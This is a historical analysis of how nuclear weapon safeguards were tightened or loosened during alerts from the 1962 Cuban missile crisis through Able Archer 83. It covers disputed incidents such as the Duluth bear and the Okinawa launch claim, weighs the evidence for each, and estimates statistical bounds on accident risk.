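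The order was risky because a Soviet strike could have destroyed the missiles while their crews waited for permission. But the fifteen Jupiters in Turkey were only about 0.4 percent of the roughly 3,500 weapons that Norris estimates the United States could have used in a full attack. As with the first Minutemen, a blocked launch order would have done little harm compared with an unauthorized launch, so tighter control was unusually easy to justify for the Jupiters.

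### Norstad and the quiet alert in Europe

On 21 October the Joint Chiefs told commanders that DEFCON 3 would take effect worldwide when Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. The same message, the State Department's *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands*, ordered forces in other areas to avoid actions that might seem provocative or alarm civilians. In Europe it was hard to raise the alert level without taking such actions.

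General Lauris Norstad, who commanded both NATO's forces and the American forces in Europe, put more weight on avoiding provocation. Woolven's *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan warned him in London on the evening of 22 October about the dangers of mobilization, citing August 1914. Norstad agreed not to put NATO on alert. He seems not to have used even the mild State of Military Vigilance, which he could declare himself to the extent that each government had delegated the authority. NATO (1962) described it as military precautions that forces could keep up for a long time without ill effects.

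His instructions to American units that day allowed tighter security, fuller staffing of command posts and equipment checks, but no measures "which could be considered provocative". U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Chronology of USAFE Response to the Cuban Crisis* (1962) records that on 23 October, with the agreement of Norstad's headquarters, the command began a "discreet" increase in readiness. It brought 92 tactical aircraft back from a training centre to their bases in Britain and doubled the number of interceptors on short alert. It also directed three fighter-bomber squadrons in Germany to hand over their nuclear targets to units in Britain, so that the squadrons could fight a conventional battle over Berlin. On 1 November the command cancelled a plan to move another squadron to a forward base because Norstad did not agree.

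The chronology also weakens the charge that General Truman Landon, who headed the command, had started his own alert on 17 October. The measures it lists for that day are extra watches at the command post, faster work on communications and a review of his units' combat readiness. But censors have blacked out several passages, including something the Joint Chiefs authorized on 27 October, so the document does not show how many aircraft in Europe were loaded with nuclear bombs.

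Norstad was generally willing to use force. In *Telegram from General Norstad to McGeorge Bundy, October 24*, he urged Kennedy to spare no effort in preparing "for ultimate action in Cuba" and to move promptly if it became necessary. He had watched the British and French hesitate at Suez in 1956 and did not want to see it again.

In Britain the gap between what the prime minister wanted and what crews did was wider. On 27 October Macmillan told the head of the Royal Air Force that he wanted no overt preparations and no alert for Bomber Command, but that it should be ready to act. Bomber Command declared a precautionary alert that afternoon. One of its group headquarters recorded that nobody had ordered crews to prepare aircraft for war. But at Coningsby, about 50 men were called back from their weekend and had every aircraft on the station ready by midnight on Sunday.

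Michael Robinson, who commanded a squadron of Victor bombers, told a seminar in 2001 that crews at Wittering had sat in their cockpits for several hours that Saturday, at five minutes' readiness, with a thermonuclear bomb in each aircraft. He was recalling events from 39 years earlier, but the Coningsby record makes his account more credible. According to a former official quoted by Woolven, the political guidance was "Nothing overt, please". Crews could follow it with live weapons aboard because it limited only what outsiders could see. Loading weapons quietly avoids provoking an enemy, but it carries all the usual risks of handling armed weapons.

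### Conventional weapons for Florida

General John Gerhart, who led the Continental Air Defense Command, required the interceptors he sent to Florida to carry conventional weapons. By the time Kennedy addressed the nation on 22 October, 104 of Air Defense Command's interceptors were ready there with conventional arms, according to McMullen and colleagues. The same day, Gerhart also ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to disperse to airfields elsewhere in the country.

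Safety may not have been his main reason. Planners had long expected nuisance raids from Cuba rather than a major offensive, and they worried most about small aircraft flying low. On 27 October a new squadron of F-102s arrived because the command wanted unguided 2.75-inch rockets for low-level targets. It was the only F-102A squadron not yet converted to carry a nuclear missile as its main weapon. The two-seat trainers that guarded three Florida bases could not carry nuclear weapons. The restriction therefore made sense for both tactics and safety, which made it easier to accept than most.

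The rules for combat also called for non-nuclear weapons. Under a plan of 26 October, an interceptor pilot who met a hostile aircraft would first try to make it land at an airport with no military importance. If it ignored him, he would fire where its pilot would be sure to see the shots. If that failed, he had to report to the commander of his air defence region, who could order the aircraft's destruction with non-nuclear weapons. The commander could consider using non-nuclear surface-to-air missiles only if their falling parts would not endanger people below.

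But the restriction no longer applied if the region commander determined that aircraft approaching from the south were part of a coordinated Soviet attack. The normal rules then returned, and he could authorize nuclear weapons. In the region covering the north-eastern states, this decision belonged to Major General Henry Viccellio. In his absence it passed to a deputy, and then to either of two colonels. Whichever officer was in charge would have had only minutes to decide whether he was facing a small fight with Cuba or a larger war, perhaps from reports as misleading as those of November 1956.

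### Soviet warheads in Cuba

McNamara told the Chiefs on 22 October that he hoped Moscow would send its forces a message like the one about the Jupiters. He did not believe that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. But according to Norris, the freighter Indigirka had delivered 90 of them on 4 October, and another 68 arrived on the 23rd. Thirty-six were for the SS-4 missiles, which could reach Washington. Soviet crews kept these in vans parked near the missile sites, so they would have had to fetch and fit them before a launch. This made a hasty launch harder, but much less so than a depot across the island would have. The commander of the missile troops later said that six to eight missiles were operational by 28 October.

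The other weapons included short-range missiles for use against an invasion. At a 1992 conference, Soviet participants said that General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had authority to use these missiles if the Americans landed and he lost contact with Moscow. Norris notes that people still disagree about whether Khrushchev ever delegated that authority. One account is that he delegated it, then withdrew it after Kennedy's speech.

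Two cables from Moscow are the best evidence for the restriction itself. On 22 October the defence ministry told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October it explicitly forbade him to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval. Moscow may have sent the second cable because it doubted the first was clear enough, or only because an invasion now looked closer. In either case, the Soviet leaders had done roughly what McNamara hoped. But they relied on their troops to obey, and Norris thinks desperate soldiers might still have fired the short-range missiles if the Americans had invaded.

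According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union was also raising the readiness of its forces at home, though not as far as the United States did. It tightened custody in Cuba more slowly. For about ten days after Khrushchev agreed to remove the long-range missiles, the Soviets still planned to leave the tactical warheads on the island, train the Cubans on the launchers and perhaps hand over the warheads later. Khrushchev and his deputy Anastas Mikoyan dropped this plan when they began to doubt that Fidel Castro would be a responsible custodian. The warheads, which the Americans had never known were in Cuba, left for the Soviet Union by ship on 1 December.

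### The torpedo on B-59

Moscow had less control at sea. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines the Soviet Navy sent toward Cuba that October, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 24 October Washington sent Moscow a telegram describing how American ships would signal submarines to surface and identify themselves (listed in the State Department's *October 24, 1962*). The signals included small explosive charges, and the submarine commanders later said that nobody had told them about the procedure. Three days later American destroyers found B-59 and dropped such charges around it.

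Navy records confirm that B-59 was chased and eventually surfaced, but the account of what happened inside comes from survivors' memories. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him. Other veterans doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. The popular claim that three officers had to agree before firing is also based on memories, and the men disagreed about what permission they had received before they sailed.

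Even if Orlov was wrong about the order, Moscow had little control over B-59 that day. The crew could not ask for instructions while submerged, and the American ships made it dangerous to come up. Keeping a submarine down was a normal Navy tactic, and it could cut a nuclear-armed crew off from the only people with authority to restrain it. McMullen and colleagues describe a destroyer doing the same to a suspected submarine off the Pacific coast that week. It was still holding the contact down twelve hours later, but the search ended the next day after four destroyers reported finding nothing.

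### Could orders replace locks?

Both politicians and soldiers tightened control during the crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev did so, as did Generals Norstad and Gerhart, and Strategic Air Command itself locked the silo lids at Malmstrom. But leaders also approved some of the loosening. Orders for 22 October, in a list published by the National Security Archive, directed bombers onto airborne alert and interceptors to dispersal bases, the latter on a "very quiet" basis. These steps put more weapons within reach of people who might fire them, even as leaders tightened the rules about who could.

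The orders could restrict only the weapons that leaders had thought about. Kennedy's message named the Jupiter missiles in Turkey but did not mention the F-100 fighters at Incirlik, also in Turkey. A squadron commander there later described control as very loose.

When communications fail, much depends on what existing orders tell people to do without further instructions. Kennedy's order forbade a launch until he authorized one, so a cut telephone line would have left the ban in force. Pliyev's initial authority, by contrast, reportedly made losing contact with Moscow one of the conditions for using the weapons. Moscow had to change that default while it could still reach him, and doing so was arguably the most valuable thing it did.

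A ban of this kind can partly make up for a missing lock, but only if it reaches every crew and every crew obeys. If fifteen separate crews each had a 99 percent chance of obeying under attack, the chance that at least one would disobey would be about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and the Jupiters' two keys would have lowered the risk, but more crews always mean more chances for an order to fail. A lock whose code is held in Washington doesn't depend on each crew's judgement, though it does depend on the code's holders surviving.

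Gerhart's restriction in Florida was more reliable than either, because an interceptor pilot there had no nuclear weapon to fire even if he lost his radio, misread an attack or ignored his instructions.

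## Alerts after 1962: 1969, 1973 and 1983

American leaders rarely raised nuclear alert levels after the Cuban missile crisis, according to the Arms Control Association. President Nixon raised them secretly in October 1969, and his administration raised them worldwide in October 1973. In November 1983, Soviet air forces in central Europe went on alert during a NATO exercise. All three alerts made forces readier to fight, but there is much less public evidence of waived safety rules or improvised launch arrangements than for 1962. Before the 1969 alert, two bomber crashes had led to the end of daily flights by nuclear-armed bombers.

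### Palomares, Thule and the end of routine airborne alert

From November 1961 Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept about a dozen armed B-52s flying each day under a programme called Chrome Dome. Being airborne protected the bombers from an attack on their bases, but any of them could crash with its weapons aboard. During the 1962 crisis SAC flew as many as 75 such flights a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*.

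On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling over Palomares, in southern Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. SAC cut its daily flights to four that year. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The next day SAC ordered crews to take the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. The Black Vault's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 Crash with 4 Hydrogen Bombs On Board* reports that Chrome Dome ended immediately, and that the accident led to a review of safety procedures and more stable explosives for nuclear weapons.

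Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, so the arming barriers inside the bombs worked. But the contamination was impossible to ignore, and it was in countries whose governments could object. By contrast, the interceptor flights of 1962 had passed without a serious accident and had helped to loosen the rules.

By 1968 SAC also had less to lose by grounding the bombers. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had wanted to end the flights in 1966, when missiles and better warning had made them less necessary. The crashes probably settled a debate that was already shifting towards ending the flights. They might not have done so in 1961, when the United States relied much more on bombers.

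The change was also narrower than it looked. Planners still had nine orbits ready for armed bombers under a plan called Giant Lance, according to Strategic Air Command's yearly history (1974). Older weapons that did not meet the 1968 safety standards also stayed on quick reaction alert until 1990.

### Nixon's secret alert of October 1969

*The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) describes the 1969 alert as a test of Nixon's "madman theory". Nixon wanted leaders in Moscow and Hanoi to believe that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. The National Security Archive (2023) reports that the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball found new evidence of his interest in seeming crazy enough to do anything. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that State Department historians found no definitive explanation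 for the alert, despite full access to the classified record.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff passed on the order in instructions that the National Security Archive has published. From 13 October, SAC stopped training flights and put bombers back on alert. The Joint Chiefs told commanders to raise readiness as far as they could without changing the DEFCON or affecting operations in Southeast Asia. If reporters asked, spokesmen were to say that the forces were only testing their readiness. A history that counts only DEFCON changes therefore omits this alert.

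Late in October SAC also sent nuclear-armed B-52s towards the Arctic under the Giant Lance plan, less than two years after the Thule crash. These flights are the clearest case of a safeguard loosening again after 1962. SAC didn't have to improvise or break a rule, because it had kept the plan for armed flights when it ended the routine ones.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not learn the purpose of the 1969 alert. Commanders had to decide for themselves what some of the orders required. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri found that officers fought or ignored some of the president's orders and often carried them out only in part. They followed others more vigorously than the wording required when this suited their own organizations. The details of the alert therefore reflected what commanders wanted as well as Nixon's strategy.

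This is dangerous for safeguards because the president and his commanders could judge the risk of war very differently. Nixon had started the alert himself, so he had little reason to think a firing order had become more likely. A commander who received the alert order without an explanation might reasonably have concluded that war was close, so his estimate of p in the decision rule could have risen a great deal while Nixon's stayed almost the same.

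Sagan and Suri judged the 1969 alert both ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds". If they are right that it failed as a signal, it added a risk of accidents without any benefit.

### DEFCON 3 in October 1973

The 1973 alert began during the war that followed Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel. Soviet leaders proposed a joint US-Soviet force to police a ceasefire and said they would consider acting alone if the United States refused. Shortly after midnight in Washington on 25 October, the Joint Chiefs ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide. Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973) shows that the command's alert force was back to normal about 38 hours later. In 1962 it had stayed above normal for about a month.

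During the alert, 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert, according to the National Security Archive. That left about five missiles not ready in a force of about 1,000. They may have been in the five Wyoming silos that SAC was preparing to hand over to contractors for modernization, which its chronology mentions. Minuteman crews kept most of their missiles ready to fire every day of the year, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

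The bombers changed more. Smithsonian Magazine reports that crews on Guam loaded B-52Ds with nuclear weapons. SAC had been using B-52Ds for conventional bombing in Southeast Asia and had kept none on nuclear alert in the continental United States since April 1972, so some crews may have been out of practice.

SAC also brought about 70 B-52Gs home from Guam and told their units to get aircraft on alert first and finish other training later. Squadrons had neglected training in 1962, but this time SAC seems to have kept an important minimum. Its plan allowed six days to move the aircraft and another six for flight training, study of the war plan and certification of the first crews. SAC recorded that the units with the most urgent alert duties met this schedule, and their first bombers returned to alert on 8 November, almost two weeks after the crisis alert ended.

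In other orders that day, SAC requested certified teams to maintain reentry vehicles (the parts of missiles that carry the warheads) and certified controllers for Vandenberg, the California base where it had armed test missiles in 1962. The maintenance crew at Malmstrom in 1962, by contrast, had never seen a live nuclear warhead. SAC cancelled both requests within 15 hours.

The reported mishap happened at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan on the afternoon of 25 October. The alert horns sounded, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post recalled them. Strategic Air Command found that workmen repairing another horn, at the base softball field, had accidentally set off the alarm. The crews had followed their procedures, and starting the engines did not authorize them to take off, so the false alarm led to nothing more. It was still a bad time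 for a false alarm, because the crews had every reason to believe it.

SAC's history describes only one relaxed rule in detail, and relaxing it made a war harder to fight without making an accidental one more likely. At DEFCON 3, eight generals were supposed to report for duty on airborne command posts or stand ready to join them. SAC had too few generals to fill every job its plans assigned to them, so it let the eight stay at their usual posts, within reach of a telephone.

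This worked at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, where the aircraft were close by, but not at Ellsworth in South Dakota. General Ray Sitton, SAC's operations chief, said that the absence of generals there would have "inhibited" sending bombers up to await orders. In December SAC cut the requirement to six generals and named the posts they would come from. As with the cartridges in 1962, a shortage had forced a change in the rules, but this shortage weakened positive control, so commanders had a strong reason to fix it.

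The uncensored parts of SAC's records contain no waiver of a nuclear weapon safety rule. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Israel authorized soldiers to attach nuclear warheads to its Jericho missiles early in the 1973 war. If so, Israel stopped keeping warheads and missiles separate because it feared defeat, rather than to send a signal.

### Soviet aircraft during Able Archer 83

Able Archer was NATO's annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. A British report quoted by the National Security Archive says that the 1983 exercise, held from 2 to 11 November, used new procedures and message formats. It also simulated moving forces from normal readiness through several alert phases, whereas forces in earlier exercises had started at general alert. Someone listening from outside could have mistaken this for preparation for war.

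The Soviet 4th Air Army went on alert, with what Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots called "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe at the time, wrote his account in January 1989. The State Department published it in its official history in 2021 but removed it after an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

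*Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reported that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs. The evidence that crews actually loaded the bombs is weaker than this suggests, because it depends heavily on a squadron of Su-17s at Neuruppin whose alert aircraft were supposed to carry an electronic jamming pod. According to the copy of the article posted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, American intelligence learned that the pod had unexpectedly caused a weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred from this that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before.

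War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that this information is incomplete and does not prove that the aircraft were loaded for nuclear war. That is a fair objection, because an unfamiliar load of conventional weapons could also unbalance an aircraft. Perroots reported preparations to use nuclear weapons, which is stronger evidence that crews were getting ready than that they had already loaded the bombs. If crews did load them, the bombs no longer had the protection of being in storage, but none of these accounts mentions a broken rule or a disabled lock.

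Sources differ on how alarmed Soviet leaders were. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. It thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to strike first or to counterattack. According to a confidential Soviet military analysis from February 1984, NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. But a CIA study cited by the National Security Archive left open how far the war scare reflected real fear and how far parts of the Soviet state had created or used it for their own ends.

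I find the board persuasive about the armed forces, but less so about the political leaders. Officers may put aircraft on alert as a precaution against an attack that their leaders consider unlikely. The alert still shows that some commanders took the danger seriously enough to act.

NATO did not respond with an alert of its own. The board praised Perroots for avoiding escalation, though the West may also have stayed calm because it missed some of the signs. The Soviet military had secretly stopped routine flying, much as SAC did in 1969. Western intelligence did not notice for almost a week, until observers saw fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, according to Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021). In its reply to Perroots, the CIA conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious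 risks of escalation. Such an alert could have started the kind of ratchet that Bracken feared.

### Why these alerts look safer than 1962

| Alert | Order | Forces affected | Safeguards known to have changed | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1969 | Nixon's order, through the Joint Chiefs, with no DEFCON change | SAC bombers and other US commands | SAC resumed armed airborne flights | Sagan and Suri; National Security Archive |
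| October 1973 | DEFCON 3 from the Joint Chiefs | US forces worldwide | Crews loaded B-52Ds on Guam; B-52G units postponed some training | Smithsonian Magazine; Strategic Air Command |
| November 1983 | Soviet military alert | Air units in East Germany and Poland | Crews prepared to use nuclear weapons; sources dispute whether they loaded them | National Security Archive; War on the Rocks |

Better locks explain little of the difference, at least for the American missiles. Locks had improved control over weapons in Europe, but Minuteman and submarine crews could still launch without an outside code in 1969 and 1973. The completion of Minuteman probably mattered more, because every squadron then had working control centers and nobody had to put two crews in one room.

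The short length of the 1973 alert is a better explanation, though only a partial one. In 38 hours, fewer parts run out and crews have less time to invent shortcuts. But in 1962, interceptors took off with nuclear rockets on the first day of the alert, and the cartridge waiver followed on the second. The 1969 alert lasted more than two weeks, so its length cannot explain why so few loosened safeguards are known from it.

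Commanders may also have needed no waiver for some rules because the armed forces had already relaxed them. If the 1964 rule on armed Genie flights at DEFCON 3 was still in force in 1973, an air defence commander could have taken the same risk as in 1962 without asking for a waiver.

Secrecy is probably the main reason the record shows so little loosening of safeguards. Censors have removed most of the pages about the 1973 alert from SAC's yearly history. The National Security Archive points out that an Air Force history released in 2009 still concealed the DEFCON 3 alert, which was already well known. What remains of SAC's chronology is mostly messages between headquarters and its units, which would seldom mention a crew's own shortcuts. The cartridge and trailer waivers of 1962 are known because a historian followed one air division closely.

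## How good the evidence is

Air Defense Command's historians, McMullen and colleagues, wrote about the 1962 alert within months, while they still had the messages and the officers remembered what they had done. They explain in their foreword that they wrote too soon to assess the experience. Their study is therefore a good guide to what units did but a poor one to how dangerous it was. Much of the evidence about Malmstrom, Incirlik and the Minuteman codes came out decades later, and some of it came from people with a position to defend.

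### From messages to memoirs

Documents written at the time are the best evidence of what leaders ordered, although an order doesn't prove that anyone obeyed it. The message about the Jupiter missiles establishes that Kennedy's instructions were sent, but not that every custodian in Turkey understood them.

Official histories written soon after an event are nearly as good, and they usually cover more because the historian can compare messages from many units. But they depend on what the units reported. For example, the chapter on the 30th Air Division, which defended the upper Midwest, relies largely on short "historical resumes" that units wrote about themselves.

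Interviews held decades later can supply things nobody wrote down, such as the squadron commander's opinion of nuclear control at Incirlik, but they are less reliable on dates, sequences and numbers. Memoirs have the same weakness, and no interviewer questions the author. In a memoir of the 1962 alert, for example, Krause refers to DEFCON 2, although Air Defense Command never went beyond DEFCON 3. The mistake is understandable because Strategic Air Command (SAC) was at DEFCON 2, and it doesn't discredit everything else Krause remembers.

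How strongly an institution's denial counts as evidence depends on what it could know and exactly what it denies. The Air Force's statement about the Minuteman code was so narrow that it could be true even if Blair was right about how crews operated the panel.

Popular retellings are the weakest kind of source, because writers introduce small errors as they copy one another. For example, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says it follows Sagan where sources conflict, but it calls the missile launched from Vandenberg on 26 October 1962 a Titan. Sagan's book calls it an Atlas, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

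| Case | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear interceptor flights and safety waivers, 1962 | Air Defense Command's own histories | Firm, though aircraft counts differ slightly |
| Kennedy's order about the Jupiters | Record of the conversation and the message that followed | Firm |
| Two crews in one control center at Malmstrom | Later official history | Fairly firm |
| Altered evidence at Malmstrom | Sagan's research, based partly on interviews | Unconfirmed |
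| Loose control at Incirlik | One commander's later recollection | Weak on details |
| Minuteman crews already had the enable code | Technical manuals and a SAC history | Firm |
| SAC chose the zeros to defeat the lock | Blair's account, against an Air Force denial | Open |
| Order to ready the torpedo on B-59 | Survivors' conflicting memories | Open |
| Armed bomber flights, 1969 | Declassified orders and later research | Firm |
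| Nuclear bombs loaded in East Germany, 1983 | Inference by intelligence analysts | Disputed |

### The bear at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence control post in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence. Investigators later decided it was a large animal, probably a bear. Sources disagree about which airfield nearly launched nuclear-armed interceptors in response to the alarm.

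McMullen and colleagues place the incident at Duluth. When the klaxon sounded, the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal, so it began to "flush" its alert aircraft, which means launching them quickly before an attack can destroy them on the ground. The F-106s had not yet taken off when the recall came. The incident led to changes in Duluth's klaxon system to keep crews from repeating the mistake.

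Sagan's better-known version places the mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin. The guard's sabotage alarm also sounded at other bases, but faulty wiring at Volk set off the klaxon that ordered interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills at DEFCON 3, so they thought war had begun. An officer checked with Duluth, learned of the error and drove onto the runway to stop them. Many retellings, including NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, use this version without mentioning the other.

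The retellings also disagree about how far the aircraft got. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says they started down the runway. In Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), Sagan says that the pilots started their engines. Racket also says that 161 F-106s were dispersed around the northern states, and other retellings give the same figure. The 161 aircraft in the official history included other types, so the retellings that call them all F-106s probably share a source, and their agreement adds little evidence.

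The best witness for Volk is Dan Barry, a pilot there. DNT Extra's *Did a black bear in Duluth nearly start a nuclear war* (2021) quotes a 2009 interview in which he remembered being second in line for takeoff when a truck sped toward the aircraft with its lights flashing. He learned about the bear only when Sagan called him, so his memory alone cannot connect the bear to what happened at Volk. But he also recalled a rumour about a drunk airman sneaking back onto the Duluth base, which suggests that pilots at Volk had heard the alarm came from Duluth.

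Barry's remark that the pilots had "never flown with a nuke on board" is puzzling, because interceptors had been arriving at Volk with nuclear rockets since 23 October. He may have meant before the crisis, or he may have reached Volk another way.

DNT Extra also reports that no aircraft at Duluth scrambled, because the guard corrected his mistake in time. The official history is more convincing on this point because it was written within months of the incident and cites a report by the 343rd Fighter Group, the squadron's parent unit.

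Two explanations could reconcile the accounts. Crews may have made the mistake at both bases, since the official history introduces the Duluth scramble with "for example". Or the only scramble may have been at Volk, where part of the 11th had been for two days, and the historian may have placed it at Duluth because that was the squadron's home. But then it would be odd that the klaxon at Duluth was the one changed.

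Two scrambles seem slightly more likely than one, because the altered klaxon in one account fits Duluth and the truck on the runway in the other fits Volk. The faulty wiring is less certain. The official history describes most links between control centres and dispersal bases as single, non-tactical lines, so an automatic alarm at Volk would probably have been a recent addition. That fits DNT Extra's story of a hurried installation, but the history mentions no such alarm.

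We can establish that a guard fired, the alarm spread, and at least one group of F-106 crews wrongly prepared to take off before somebody stopped them. The 343rd Fighter Group's report and the declassified documents Sagan used might settle the rest. The official history seems to be stamped as released in 2010, 17 years after Sagan's book, so he may not have seen it.

The location matters because the two versions imply different causes. If the scramble happened at Duluth, crews misunderstood a signal at their permanent base, and the alert exposed an existing weakness. If hurried wiring caused it at Volk, the dispersal had created a new weakness. Neither version requires anyone to have broken a nuclear safety rule, and a scramble was still far from nuclear use. Ray Klosowski, a retired Air National Guard general who came to Duluth in 1964, told DNT Extra that other controls would have kept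 the pilots from firing before they knew what was happening.

### The launch order on Okinawa

John Bordne, who was a missile mechanic on Okinawa, says his crew received a mistaken order on 28 October 1962 to launch its four nuclear-armed Mace missiles. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015) was an early report of his story.

Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* sets out Bordne's account. In his telling, the coded order appeared genuine, but only one of the crew's missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union, and the captain refused to fire at the other countries. When a lieutenant in charge of another crew went ahead, the captain sent two airmen with pistols to stop him. The captain then asked the major who had sent the order to confirm or cancel it, and the major cancelled it.

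Six other airmen assigned to the Okinawa sites disputed the story. Gene Stirewalt, who maintained warheads and helped review the crews' work, remembered three alerts on his shift but no launch order. He said his team would have been "neck-deep" in the investigation after a near-launch. Dave Cooper, who maintained missile engines, said a mechanic in Bordne's position could not have known the targets.

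Ota said another member of Bordne's crew had confirmed the account. But when Stars and Stripes found this man, he said he had been in the power room and knew nothing about a launch order until Bordne told him decades later. The captain is dead, and Air Force historians have found no record of the incident.

Sagan told Stars and Stripes that if a squadron history didn't mention the incident, that would not be strong evidence against Bordne, because units sometimes cover up embarrassing events. This is a good reason not to rely on official files alone. But by Bordne's account at least three other crews received the same order, so many people should remember it, yet nobody has independently confirmed it. Bordne says that only he has permission to talk and that his critics are lying or jealous, but neither claim helps anyone check his account.

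Bordne's story is too weak to support any conclusion about control of the missiles. Bordne may have turned one of the alerts Stirewalt remembered into something larger. Larry Havemann, who did the same job as Bordne, thought somebody might have misinterpreted a message. Even if the story is true, the danger came from a mistaken order that looked valid, not from anyone loosening a safeguard. A coded lock would not have helped if the unlocking code came with the order.

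### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Because of the politics of blame that Sagan describes, units that broke a safety rule had good reason to leave the violation out of their reports. Minor, approved waivers are therefore more likely to appear in the files than serious violations.

Secrecy also limits the evidence. When Burr of the National Security Archive asked the Air Force for the full history of the Okinawa missile units, the expected wait was up to eight years. Soviet files are even harder to get. Few cases of loosened safeguards are known on the Soviet side. That may be because Soviet control was tighter, as Blair believed, but it may also be because outsiders have seen so little.

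The number of accidents also depends on what counts as one. The American military has long said there were no more than 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents, sometimes called "Broken Arrows". The journalist Eric Schlosser considers its list inaccurate and incomplete. Blair (2014) reports that Schlosser obtained a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968. Many of those incidents may have been trivial, so the larger figure is no better as a measure of danger.

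The evidence is also biased in the opposite direction, because researchers and campaigners look for near-disasters and rarely write about alerts on which every crew followed the rules. For example, an anti-nuclear group helped bring Bordne to a United Nations panel before other veterans had supported his claim. These biases do not cancel out, because secrecy keeps some violations from being counted, while the search for near-disasters can make the known cases seem more dangerous or more typical than they were.

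### What safe alerts can prove

Suppose every alert carries the same independent chance, r, of a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered. The chance that n alerts all end safely is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of r at which a safe run that long would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. This approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

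| What is counted | n | What did not happen | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide DEFCON rises | 4 | Unordered nuclear explosion | 53% per alert |
| The same plus a dozen regional alerts | 16 | Unordered nuclear explosion | 17% per alert |
| Interceptor flights with nuclear rockets, 1962 | 517 | Serious accident | 0.58% per flight |
| Nuclear weapons loaded and unloaded, 1962 | 2,200 | Serious accident | 0.14% per weapon |

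The first two bounds are far above any plausible risk, so we can learn very little from the number of safe alerts alone. The choice of n is also debatable. The blog post *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) lists regional DEFCON changes in Korea in 1976 and 1979 and near Iraq in 1991, as well as precautions taken without a DEFCON change. Adding quieter alerts lowers the bound, but requires assuming they were as risky as October 1962.

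Counting individual weapons makes the bound much smaller, but it doesn't make another alert look any safer. The safe outcome in 1962 doesn't by itself rule out a risk of 0.14 percent per weapon, and at that risk a second alert with 2,200 weapons would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one serious accident.

The real risk may be far below the upper bound. Engineers know how the arming barriers work, and the barriers held in the crashes at Palomares and Thule. Together, these facts are better evidence that an accidental nuclear explosion was unlikely than a count of alerts that passed without incident.

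Alarming calculations call for the same caution. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that if each of 20 mishaps had a one-in-100 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving them all would be 82 percent. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows the risk in each case, and these 20 were chosen because they were frightening.

The absence of an accident also does not prove that crews kept their safeguards. If a barrier is needed in only one alert in 1,000, it could have been missing from all 16 alerts in the table and the chance of no accident would still have been 98 percent.

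### Reading a near-accident as failure or success

There were so few alerts that Sagan and scholars of highly reliable organizations disagree largely about how to interpret close calls. Sagan draws on normal accidents theory, while the high reliability scholars expect training, backups and learning from mistakes to prevent most accidents.

On 24 November 1961 SAC headquarters lost contact with the North American air defence command, NORAD, and through it with three early-warning radar sites. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, but all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines, with orders not to take off until told. A B-52 flying near Greenland contacted the radar station there and reported that there had been no attack, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

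Sagan's side can argue that a broken motor looked like the start of a war because the backup lines shared a hidden fault. The other side can answer that another backup, the bomber, worked, and that no armed aircraft took off in response to the false warning. Both accounts are accurate, but the two sides disagree about whether to judge the organization by the protections that failed or by the one that worked.

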